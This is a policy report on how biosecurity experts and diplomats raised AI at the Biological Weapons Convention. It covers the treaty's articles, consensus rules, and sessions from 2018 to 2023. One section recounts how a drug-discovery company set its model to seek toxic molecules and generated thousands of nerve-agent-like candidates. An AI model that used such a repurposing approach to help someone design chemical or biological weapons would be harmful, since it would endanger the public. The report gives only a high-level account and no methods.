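# How biosecurity experts and diplomats raised AI at the Biological Weapons Convention, and what came of it

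## What the Biological Weapons Convention is and how a subject reaches its agenda

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It binds 189 countries, known as states parties, according to its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The states parties meet in Geneva. They have no inspectors, no organisation to run the treaty and no permanent scientific body to advise them.

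Since the early 2020s, biosecurity organisations, UN officials and some national delegations have tried to get the states parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to address artificial intelligence, because AI models can help people with biological work and can in some cases design biological material. Their main opportunity has been a Working Group that the states created in 2022 to find ways of strengthening the treaty. Its tenth and last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. How far they can get depends on what the treaty already covers and how its members make decisions.

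### What the treaty bans and requires

Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, make, store or otherwise obtain biological agents or toxins in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile ends. The article does not list forbidden agents, because the ban depends on the purpose for which an agent is held. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a warhead. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, although the phrase does not occur in the treaty.

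The article also applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore bans a toxin that a state designed with an AI model for hostile use on the same terms as one that it extracted from a plant, even if nobody had seen the molecule before. Because the ban covers such toxins without an amendment, people who want the BWC to take up AI have to base their case on whether states would notice such a weapon, could prevent it, or would keep up with the science that makes it possible.

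The criterion covers weapons more clearly than the tools used to design them. A model that designs proteins is neither an agent nor a toxin, and the same model may serve a vaccine developer. A state that trains a model specifically to design weapons is probably already "developing" them, if its intent can be shown, but the treaty has no test for showing it. Any ban based on purpose has this problem, because outsiders see only the laboratory or the software and have to infer what it is for.

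Four other articles matter for AI. The first, Article III, forbids states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone to make them. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Article IV obliges each state to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty binds only states, so it reaches private people, universities and AI companies through Article IV. But each government chooses its own measures, so it would be hard to show that one had breached the treaty by deciding that AI models needed no biosecurity rules.

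Article X, by contrast, commits states parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes, and gives them a right to take part in it. For decades, importing countries have wanted to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. A proposal to restrict access to AI models trained on biological data would very likely raise the same dispute.

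Article XII provides for a Review Conference, which in practice meets about every five years and makes the main decisions about the treaty. The article requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty, which is the clearest basis in the text for raising AI. The Ninth Review Conference met in 2022 and the Tenth is due in 2027, a long interval given how quickly AI develops.

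### Two kinds of AI and two different worries

Delegates and experts at the BWC often use the single term "AI" for two kinds of model that raise different problems for the treaty.

Large language models are general AI models trained mainly on text. They can explain a scientific paper, plan a piece of work, or help someone find out why an experiment failed. The worry is that more people could attempt to make a weapon, because a model that keeps answering questions at a specialist's level might help someone with little training try what once took a trained team. But much laboratory skill comes only with practice, and written advice does not supply materials or equipment. People who study the question disagree about how much difference the models make.

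Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genome sequences, to predict or design biological material. The worry with these tools is mainly what capable people, including those in a state programme, could make, and less what untrained people could. They might make an agent with properties not found in nature, or one different enough from known agents that safeguards built around lists would miss it. Somebody would still have to build and test any design, and the tools have obvious uses in medicine. When Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the Working Group, opened its August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and spoke of both new security challenges and medical opportunities. His remarks appear in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working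 Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has covered BWC meetings since 2006.

The distinction between language models and design tools is not firm, since a language model can operate a design tool for a user and so reduce the skill the tool requires. It is still useful for the treaty. The fear that a lone amateur will misuse a language model mainly concerns Article IV and national law. Design tools raise that concern too, but they also affect what states themselves might do, which Article I governs. In addition, they expose a mismatch between the treaty, which bans activities based on their purpose, and national controls, which often rely on lists of named agents.

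### No inspectors and a staff of four

The BWC has no verification system, meaning no agreed methods for checking whether states comply with it. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can request consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the only Article VI complaint so far, in 2022.

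Instead, the states parties exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. No international body checks these reports. As of September 2025, the record number of reporting states was 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. None of the reporting headings concerns AI models.

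The Unit, created in 2006, sits in the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office and is funded entirely by contributions from states parties. The 2022 Review Conference decided to enlarge it from three staff to four. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which serves the treaty on chemical weapons, had about 500 staff in 2018. For 2026 its member states approved spending of €82.9 million and 210 inspections under the article that covers the chemical industry, according to the budget decision of the OPCW (2025). The BWC's annual budget is just over US$2.1 million, according to September 2024 figures in the introductory booklet *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*. Four people who also organise every meeting and process every report can hardly assess AI models as well, so the states parties have to rely on governments or outside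 sources for information about AI. A proposed science and technology mechanism is meant to fill this gap.

States once tried to add inspections to the BWC. In 1991 the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures. The group studied 21, from satellite surveillance to on-site sampling, and concluded in 1993 that some of them would strengthen the treaty. A special conference in 1994 then created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. That group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, and its draft provided for an international organisation whose staff would visit declared facilities and investigate suspect ones. States remained divided over the scope of the visits and over export controls. In March 2001 the chairman proposed a 210-page compromise. The negotiation collapsed after the administration of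 George W. Bush rejected both the text and its underlying approach in July, arguing that it would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests.

### Consensus, and who may act

Only states parties negotiate, and they adopt texts by consensus. In practice, a text can pass without every state party favouring it, as long as none objects. CBW Events reports that Meyer described consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. The rule protects small countries from being outvoted, but it lets one delegation block a text that 188 others would accept.

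The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance. *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) suggests that procedural decisions at the Working Group's December 2025 session, such as which observers could attend, took only a few minutes. A week later, the annual Meeting of States Parties adopted an agenda, but its report records that "no consensus" was reached on its programme of work or its rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). The unadopted *Provisional programme of work* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) included the time set aside for statements by non-governmental organisations.

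States parties also disagree about how much the annual meeting may decide. In August 2026 Meyer set aside that question and the role of consensus in any new bodies so that work on the rest of the text could continue.

Non-governmental groups (here mostly think tanks, universities and charities) have no vote and cannot submit a formal document. They can speak in an informal session when there is one, hold side events, and talk to delegates in Geneva or in their capitals. A government may also invite an outside expert to join its delegation as an adviser. Only this last route can get an expert into closed meetings, which matter a good deal late in a negotiation. For most of two days in August 2026, for example, the Working Group met in small groups behind closed doors. But advisers are limited in what they can say there, because they speak for the government.

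Some smaller delegations told Guthrie that week that they could not follow all the parallel groups, and several had only one person available most of the time. A short, clear note from outside may well be the only technical advice on AI that a delegation of that size receives.

### From a briefing to a decision

A concern about AI raised outside government usually has to go through a briefing, a side event, a working paper and a chair's draft before states can adopt a text by consensus. Most concerns stop at an early stage. A government with its own idea can skip the briefing and the side event.

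A briefing is a conversation or document that informs delegates. It commits nobody to anything and may leave no public record, so its influence is hard to establish. A group can truthfully report that it briefed thirty delegations even if none of them changed its position.

Side events are meetings held on the margins of a session, with no standing in the negotiation. The United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025), a timetable entry, lists a 45-minute side event at the Palais des Nations in December 2025, starting at 9 a.m. States also host side events. Four days later, the United States held one on its proposal to use AI in verifying the treaty, and CBW Events (2025) took the presence of an American under secretary of state as a sign of high-level political attention. Senior attendance does not necessarily bring an event's content into the negotiation, however. UNODA (2026) listed Meyer and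 the EU's ambassador as speakers at an August 2026 event where young biosecurity fellows presented posters, but none of the posters entered the negotiation.

One or more states parties can put the concern on the official record by formally submitting a working paper to a session. The sponsors take a public position, which they may later drop, and the other states don't have to reply. The closing report of the December 2025 session merely listed the four working papers submitted to it, as CBW Events (2025) noted. When the August 2026 session opened, only Iran had submitted a working paper, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. An outside group cannot submit a working paper on its own and needs a government willing to sponsor the idea.

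An idea becomes a candidate for agreement when it enters the chair's draft. The Working Group's chair circulated the first full text, with draft recommendations on all seven of the group's topics, in July 2025 and has revised it many times since. The later versions are colour-coded. Green marks wording that delegations have agreed in a formal meeting, and yellow marks wording agreed only in informal talks. Uncoloured text is still open, with square brackets around proposals that some delegations have not accepted. A passage's inclusion in the draft shows that the chair thinks it might win consensus, or at least that somebody insists on it.

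Even green text is provisional. Delegations agree to it *ad referendum*, assuming they will later agree on the whole document, and no state has to stand by it if they don't. Yellow text is even less settled. On the first day of the August 2026 session, the chair tried to turn yellow paragraphs green, and a delegation objected to the first one. More objections followed, and Meyer asked delegations why they had agreed to wording in the informal talks that they could not accept in the formal meeting.

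A consensus decision by the Working Group would be only a recommendation. Its report goes to the Review Conference, or to a special conference if states ask for one, which then decides on any further action. The Review Conference can create bodies and set programmes of work. It can also record a shared reading of the treaty, which carries political weight but does not amend the text. For example, Article I does not mention the *use* of biological weapons, but in 1996 the Fourth Review Conference reaffirmed that use would violate the treaty. The Conference could make a statement about AI in the same way.

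Meyer told the August session that the group might have to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of its report into effect immediately, because anything that only began a new process would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032. A decision in Geneva would also be addressed to governments, so an AI developer would not have to change anything until its own government passed a law or wrote a rule.

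## AI in arms-control science meetings before the 2022 review conference

AI came up only briefly at the Biological Weapons Convention before the Working Group existed. The earliest discussion of AI in the official record of a BWC meeting appears to be from an expert meeting in Geneva in summer 2019, where an outside researcher raised the subject at the chair's invitation. The best-known warning of the period came from a workshop that a Swiss government laboratory organised in 2021, and it concerned chemical weapons, which fall under a different treaty.

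### The expert meetings in Geneva

In December 2017 the states parties agreed on a modest programme of talks for 2018 to 2020. They would meet for twelve days a year, with eight days for five expert meetings and four for the annual Meeting of States Parties. Two of the eight expert days went to science and technology. States asked the experts to pay particular attention to the positive implications of new science, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the secretariat wrote a general background document for each meeting.

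States chose genome editing as the special topic for the first science meeting, held in August 2018. Guthrie covered both days for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of non-governmental groups. His reports, BWPP's *MX report 4* (2018) and *MX report 5* (2018), mention CRISPR (a technique for making precise changes to genetic sequences), gene drives, cheaper sequencing and the folding of DNA into three-dimensional shapes, but not AI. Møller, the head of the UN's Geneva office, did not name AI either when he opened the meeting. His speech, *Biological Weapons Convention; 2018 Meeting of Experts* (2018), covered the benefits and dangers of new technology in general.

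Some delegations doubted that new techniques would matter much in the near term. The Netherlands said that over the next five years an attacker was more likely to use a naturally occurring organism than an engineered one, and France agreed. Guthrie also observed that few delegations were willing to speak about science at all, which suggested that few would discuss a subject as technical as AI.

The second science meeting took place on 31 July and 2 August 2019. Its chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, invited three independent experts as "Guests of the Meeting", who could speak in open sessions without committing any state. One of them, Eleonore Pauwels of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, spoke about the convergence of AI, cyber technology and biotechnology, according to a participant writing for The Trench, a disarmament research initiative. Her subject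 was near the end of the official agenda, under "any other" developments, but Nikolaichik changed the order and she spoke on the first morning. In March 2019, SIPRI's *BIO PLUS X* had already covered AI in connection with the treaty.

Fourteen states parties and the European Union joined the discussion that followed, which also covered talks by the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The official report does not identify who spoke about AI, so the best evidence of what they said is Nikolaichik's summary. He wrote that states discussed the implications of the convergence, acknowledged its benefits and potential for misuse, and heard a call for experts in cyber security and biosecurity to cooperate more closely. Delegates also insisted that all states should share the benefits and that nobody should restrict the exchange of knowledge and equipment. The Article X dispute over access to technology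 therefore extended to AI from the start, before anybody had proposed restricting AI models.

The meeting noted that it had not agreed the chair's summary and that the summary had no status. Delegations had submitted seven working papers, on subjects such as synthetic biology and risk assessment, and none had AI in its title. So states were willing to discuss AI when a guest raised it, but there is no sign that any of them promoted the issue themselves. The *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, adds that participants thought the international community still understood these threats poorly.

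Non-governmental groups had other priorities too. On 8 August 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a lunchtime side event in Geneva. BWPP reported that the event was about powerful actors and high-impact biological threats.

States put more effort into deciding who should follow science on their behalf. Germany, with the Netherlands, Sweden and later Chile, proposed a standing forum of scientific experts. Many delegations liked the general idea, but some questioned the need for any new body. Near the end of the 2019 meeting, one state asked for the report to recommend a scientific advisory committee. Several delegations objected to the procedure or the wording, and the proposal ended up in the chair's summary. In the next series of meetings, delegates compared a small panel, which could examine a new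 issue quickly and in depth, with a body open to every state. In BWPP's *MX report 2*, Guthrie predicted a hybrid of the two, and the Working Group later drafted one.

### The question from Spiez

In 2014 Switzerland began a series of meetings called Spiez CONVERGENCE at Spiez Laboratory, the country's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory organises them with a security studies centre at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The name refers to the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. Chemists now synthesise biological molecules, and manufacturers use enzymes to make chemicals, so a development in either field can affect both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties.

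The organisers, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that they choose topics and speakers based on the research's potential to affect the treaties. They then bring scientists and companies together with government officials who work on arms control. The organisers have an interest in presenting the series as useful, but the company in the AI case gave a similar account of how its work began.

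AI was on the programme of the Spiez CONVERGENCE workshop in September 2018, ten months before Pauwels spoke in Geneva. Two of the laboratory's staff reported on the workshop that November, at a session for diplomats during a review conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI took up one of their 24 slides. Mogl and Schmidt (2018), in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, said that machine learning could predict how chemical reactions would perform and suggest structures with improved properties, and that it needed reliable safeguards. They added that the discussions had shifted since 2014 from materials and equipment towards information, automation and remote manufacturing.

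The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk at the next workshop about how somebody might misuse AI drug-discovery software. The small firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. The request came in 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company's scientists later wrote that they had never considered such misuse, although they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins and had recently published models for predicting toxicity.

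Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried it out with their software, which normally helps them find promising medicines and avoid toxic molecules. They had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules, many of which it predicted would be more toxic than VX. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they didn't refine the list or test anything on it.

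The company presented the work at an online, invitation-only workshop in September 2021, according to Spiez Laboratory's *International conferences in September 2021* (2021). In March 2022, Urbina and Ekins published a commentary about the work in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Invernizzi contributed in a personal capacity and also helped write the organisers' article.

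### Forty thousand molecules on a computer

The candidates existed only as structures on a computer. The company did not check whether a chemist could make them, and nobody measured their toxicity. The paper reported that the new molecules were quite unlike those used to train the toxicity model, and such predictions tend to be less reliable for molecules less like the training data. It acknowledged that causing serious harm would still take some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology. But it also said that machine learning dramatically lowered the technical threshold, a much larger claim than the exercise could support.

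Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into working weapons. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software without evidence that it would help someone build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was more worried, because generating so many hazardous candidates so quickly might still speed up a weapons effort. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) more bluntly called the prospect of AI inventing chemical agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough such agents.

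A group that wants a nerve agent already has designs available, and Brackmann and colleagues thought that the traditional agents would be easier to use than new ones. They pointed out that any of the new molecules would still count as a chemical weapon if somebody used it as one. Novel designs would matter more to a capable state that wanted a substance that isn't on the lists inspectors rely on. The exercise showed that a company could turn a medical tool towards harm in an evening, and that this one had never considered the possibility before it received the invitation.

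The paper showed very little about pathogens. A nerve agent poisons the people exposed to it, whereas a virus has to infect a host, multiply and, to cause an epidemic, spread. A model that estimates the toxicity of small molecules cannot predict whether a virus will do these things. The closest link to the BWC is toxins, poisons produced by living things, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers. The paper suggested that similar tools would apply to larger molecules such as peptides, which include some toxins, but it reported no test of this.

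Press coverage tended to blur the distinction between chemical and biological weapons. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) used the right term in its headline but then said the algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". The paper had contributed to some of this confusion by using the phrase "biochemical weapons", which King's College London, a co-author's university, repeated in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The difference matters in practice for delegates in Geneva because a government could fairly reply that a warning about nerve agents belongs with the OPCW in The Hague.

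The exercise is now out of date as evidence of what AI can do, because the reports of AI-designed viruses that Meyer cited in August 2026 go well beyond it.

### A workshop was not a negotiation

The warning began as a conference talk, and the researchers went on to brief the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be a useful springboard for policy. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, host Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Later papers on language models for chemistry and on AI protein design cited the commentary. In July 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published a one-page follow-up, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. How much of such work scientists should publish remained unsettled. The National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks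 of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) announced a two-day workshop on that question for computational and generative AI studies in biology.

The Spiez organisers can fairly claim to have prompted the experiment, since the company had the software and expertise for years but tried it only after an arms-control body asked. Somebody else might well have run a similar test before long, and Lentzos was already writing about the wider problem. In *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, Hendrix recalled Lentzos's December 2020 article on how new technology might make possible biological weapons aimed at particular groups or even individuals.

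Pauwels had also spoken about AI in Geneva, in 2019, but this led only to a paragraph without formal status. The outcomes probably differed partly because of what the speakers were asked to do. Pauwels gave an overview of several converging technologies, while the Spiez organisers asked a company to examine its own product. That produced a specific result, which journalists could report and chemists could dispute. The Spiez participants also didn't have to agree on a text or maintain a consensus.

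Repeated workshops can calm fears as well as raise them, because participants can correct an exaggerated warning at a later meeting, which a single briefing to delegates doesn't allow. Brackmann and colleagues recall early concern that 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment and so get around export controls. When the organisers returned to the subject in later years, the technology had not developed as people had feared.

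The workshop could not commit any government to action. The commentary's recommendations were mainly for companies, universities and scientific societies. These included a code of conduct for firms, ethics training for students, controls on who could use the models, and a hotline for reporting misuse. None required a decision by the states parties to the BWC, and a company could have adopted most of them immediately.

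Switzerland could have raised the subject at the BWC itself, since it regularly submitted working papers on science. In August 2018 it told the expert meeting about advances in DNA folding, a topic that the Spiez workshop examined the following month. But this route depended on one government's interest. In September 2022, shortly before the Ninth Review Conference, Brackmann and colleagues also complained that without an agreed process for reviewing science, the work fell to whichever states chose to do it.

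## The 2022 review conference and the first working group sessions, 2022-2023

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, a year late because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It created the Working Group and asked it to design a permanent arrangement for reviewing scientific developments. Most later attempts to make AI a regular topic at the BWC have built on those two decisions, although there is no sign that AI influenced either of them.

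### A deadlock over verification

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, called it an opportunity to break a two-decade deadlock (Guthrie, *The Ninth BWC Review Conference*, 2022). The deadlock began in 2001, when the United States rejected the inspection protocol. States kept meeting every year, but they had to choose their topics by consensus, and some resisted any discussion of verification. Experts could talk fairly freely at their own meetings, but the annual political meetings then failed to agree on any conclusions from those talks (Guthrie, *The BWC Working Group*, 2023). In 2016 Iran removed the substantive parts of the Eighth Review Conference's final document, arguing that a full programme of talks would make governments too comfortable without a legally binding agreement.

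The main change by 2022 was in the American position. Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, had proposed a working group whose topics would include measures to "enhance assurance of compliance". Canada and the Netherlands submitted a draft decision to set up a temporary group of experts, and at least 25 other states co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). At the conference, the United States spoke favourably of "verification measures" for the first time in many Review Conferences. Several Western governments that had said little while Washington was opposed now called openly for formal compliance measures.

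Relations between the major powers were otherwise very bad. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and was making allegations about American-funded laboratories there. Its delegates interrupted Ukraine's statement with four points of order and objected when NATO, an observer, took the floor. Russia also left the Eastern European group of states and declared itself a regional group of one.

The conference nevertheless agreed, on its last evening, to set up a Working Group open to all states parties. Paragraph 8 of the decisions asks the group to identify, examine and develop ways of strengthening the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures", and lists seven topics:

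- international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which covers help for a state endangered by a breach of the treaty;
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

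AI is not on the list, but delegates could raise it under several topics, most obviously science. A delegation could also propose rules for AI companies under national implementation, or AI as a tool for verification. The same paragraph requires that any measures support scientific research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". A state that opposed limits on access to AI models could cite that wording.

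The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. Guthrie described the result as "consensus by deferral", because states had left their hardest decisions to the new group. He asked whether the same disagreements would reappear there.

### How the science text shrank in the last week

Almost every delegation that mentioned science in the opening debate supported regular scientific review. Iran instead emphasised that any review should have "tangible results for developing states". By the second week, a review process had more vocal support than any other element of the proposed package, though at least one delegation criticised it strongly.

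Successive drafts in the final week contained less and less about how it would work, as Guthrie's reports show:

| Draft under discussion | Arrangement for reviewing science | New posts in the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 December | A "Scientific Advisory Process" with a hybrid structure, part open to all states and part limited in size | Four, including a science officer |
| Wednesday 14 December | A "Scientific Advisory Board", still a hybrid but with far less detail | Two, including a science officer |
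| Thursday 15 December | A "Scientific Advisory Group", with a small "Scientific Reporting Committee" | Two, including a science officer |
| Friday 16 December (adopted) | A "mechanism" with no name or structure, for the Working Group to design | One, with no specified duties |

Some of the early cuts made agreement harder. On Wednesday, delegations asked how the separate parts of the science body would work, because the drafters had taken out the explanation. Others complained that the package didn't balance science and cooperation. Late that day, Iran rejected most of the package. When asked why, its delegation cited sanctions, which were unrelated to how states should review science.

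On Thursday evening negotiators discussed the science and cooperation bodies together. They left most of the cooperation text in place but shortened the science text. Shortly after 11 p.m. a much smaller group continued in a room behind the conference hall. Guthrie does not identify who asked for each cut, but he wrote that a very small proportion of delegations had prevented serious progress on cooperation and compliance.

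By Friday evening the text no longer included the details of either body. In paragraph 19 the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise states parties. It asks the Working Group for recommendations on how to set the mechanism up. Paragraph 18 uses almost the same words for a cooperation mechanism. Neither paragraph covers who would sit on the body, who would choose its subjects, who would pay for it or when it would start.

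The main drawback was delay. Under the previous day's draft, states could have begun work immediately in the Working Group and both mechanisms, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. Instead, they first had to negotiate what the science body would be. They were still negotiating this in August 2026, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

The secretariat did not get its science officer either, only one extra post until 2027, which Guthrie understood would include both science and cooperation work. Money alone does not explain this modest result, since two-thirds of states parties paid less than US$1,000 a year towards the treaty. The secretariat estimated that a state paying $7,000 would pay roughly $8,000 the following year under the programme the conference adopted.

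### A conference that left AI out

Neither the conference's account of its own work nor its decisions mention AI. The secretariat compiled its background paper on new science from information that states parties had sent in, so AI could appear there only if a government had thought it worth reporting. Guthrie's reports on the three-week conference do not mention AI either.

The conference might have addressed AI in its article-by-article review of the treaty. In the discussion of Article I, many delegates thought the 2016 wording already covered every scientific development, while others wanted to highlight particular ones. On the last day, Bencini asked whether everyone could accept the review section as a whole. After many minutes of near-silence, Russia said it could not, and the section was left out of the final document. The states parties therefore issued no new interpretation of Article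 I in 2022, and their next regular opportunity is in 2027.

Forty-eight non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the conference, and on the third day delegates heard a joint statement and 12 individual ones. The speakers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, King's College London and the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. Guthrie lists the speakers but does not summarise what they said, so it is unclear from his record whether any of them raised AI.

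Their side events give a better idea of their priorities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative held one on investigating outbreaks of unknown origin and another on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would let manufacturers refuse to make dangerous sequences. None of the side events that Guthrie lists by title was explicitly about AI. DNA screening is relevant to AI, because someone with a hazardous AI-generated design may still need to order the DNA, but the Initiative promoted it as a general safeguard.

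Outside experts also missed much of the negotiation on science. At the end of the first week, delegates disagreed about whether a drafting committee could begin work. They compromised on an informal meeting with the same chair and business, closed to everyone outside the states parties' delegations. Delegates there heard from the officials responsible for each subject, including science, and later discussed the officials' first draft of the decisions.

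### March 2023: organising the Working Group

The Working Group first met on 15 and 16 March 2023 to organize its work. It elected Flávio Damico, Brazil's ambassador, as chair. Damico was already chairing a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, so Camille Petit of France, one of his vice-chairs, ran the two-day session.

Even agreeing on an agenda took time, because some delegates wanted one for the two-day meeting and others wanted one for the group's entire term. They settled on the longer version and added separate time for each of the two mechanisms. In its first year the group would discuss every topic except assistance under Article VII. It would spend three days in August on science and one more day on the science mechanism.

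Guthrie noticed that delegates disagreed about what the working group should produce. Ken Ward, the American ambassador, wanted it to identify building blocks for a later formal negotiation. Other delegates told Guthrie that it should put together a set of measures for a new body to develop further. Under either approach, the group would at most design or recommend a body that could assess a technology such as AI, rather than make the assessment itself.

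### AI in the August debate

The Second Session ran from 7 to 18 August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then one of the most capable large language models. Procedural disputes took up much of the opening day. Russia objected to flexibility over statements by non-governmental groups and to beginning with presentations by international bodies. It then complained that the European Union, an observer, was about to speak before states parties. Damico called a 15-minute break to find a solution, but the meeting resumed nearly two hours later without one. He asked whether any state party wanted to speak. None did, so the EU read its statement.

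The science discussion began on 11 August and took three working days. Delegates mentioned AI more often than any other advance outside the life sciences, according to Guthrie's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023). They noted that AI tools could find new and cheaper routes to drugs and help disease surveillance detect outbreaks earlier. But the tools might also find cheaper ways of making pathogens more infectious or more resistant to treatment.

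The worry about pathogens is mostly about biological design tools. Guthrie's summary does not mention a chatbot guiding an untrained person through laboratory work, although GPT-4 had recently come out. It includes the general point that cheaper techniques let more people run their own biological experiments, but does not connect this with AI.

AI had become a standard example in the science debate since 2019, when an invited guest introduced the subject. The discussion still seems to have been shallow. Guthrie does not name the delegations that spoke about AI, and he reports no proposal for dealing with it. Apart from the science mechanism, codes of conduct for scientists attracted the most attention of any measure, especially the Tianjin guidelines, which a global network of science academies had endorsed in 2021.

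The meeting had time for more discussion of science, but delegations asked to speak less often than the schedule allowed. This left long pauses, and some of the spare time went to informal consultations. Guthrie had noticed a similar reluctance to discuss science in 2018. Many diplomats probably had no instructions on a subject this technical, or no specialist with them.

Before the session, Guthrie had used AI to illustrate this difficulty. He wrote that identifying an important advance is not enough, because somebody then has to work out its implications, and that more implications of AI were likely to emerge. The delegates in August could all see that AI mattered, but they had no body that could tell them how much an AI model would help a weapons programme, or which models raised the greatest concern.

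The invited speakers came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency and an association of science academies, and none represented an AI developer. Delegates used much of the question time to ask how these organisations chose subjects for study, appointed their advisers and paid for the advice.

### The working papers and the question of who should advise

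Delegations had submitted several working papers on science, and speakers referred most often to those from the United States (WP.4), the United Kingdom (WP.8) and Iran (WP.12). Guthrie treats them as papers on relevant scientific developments and does not connect the remarks about AI with any of them. Iran had rejected most of the package the previous December, but it was evidently still willing to discuss science.

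Many delegations preferred to start work on the mechanism itself from a paper that North Macedonia had submitted as the Review Conference closed. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat, had led the science negotiations at the conference and was one of the officials Damico chose to guide them in the Working Group. On 15 August, he and his colleagues circulated a short discussion note that drew on the paper. The Working Group therefore had a chance to restore much of what negotiators had cut in December.

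Many speakers wanted scientific advice to be apolitical, independent and drawn from varied sources. Guthrie remarked that this is difficult because few decisions under the treaty are purely scientific. An assessment of an AI model, for example, could affect a government's views on export controls and on its own industry. Many delegations also insisted that any review examine benefits as well as risks. Others asked what a BWC body would add when organisations such as the WHO and the OPCW already had their own scientific advisers.

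The choice between a small panel and a body open to every state also affected who would pay. A panel would probably need central funding, whereas in an open body each participating government would pay for its own experts. Poorer states could therefore have the right to attend but be unable to send anyone who understood AI.

The Working Group spent 16 August on the mechanism alone, according to Guthrie's *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism* (2023). Damico then compiled the proposals in a paper, which UNODA lists among the session's documents. The compilation kept every delegation's proposal under consideration and left the choice between them for later.

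Non-governmental groups had little part in the formal science debate. Only one asked to speak during the three days, and it did so at the end of Monday morning. Guthrie does not name it or report what it asked for. At a side event during the session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a non-governmental group that works on verification, launched a database of the laws and other measures that states use to carry out the treaty. Such a database could eventually show which governments had biosecurity rules for AI models, but Guthrie's description of it does not mention AI.

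### December 2023: no discussion allowed

The Third Session, from 4 to 8 December 2023, had no time set aside for science. The programme gave three days to compliance and verification, one to confidence-building, and one to organisation and finance. A delegation could still have brought up AI under verification, but the accusations about Ukraine continued there too. In August, Russia had submitted a paper questioning whether the United States and Ukraine were complying with the treaty, and both had rejected its claims. According to SIPRI, Russia submitted another paper in December on what it called their military biological activities.

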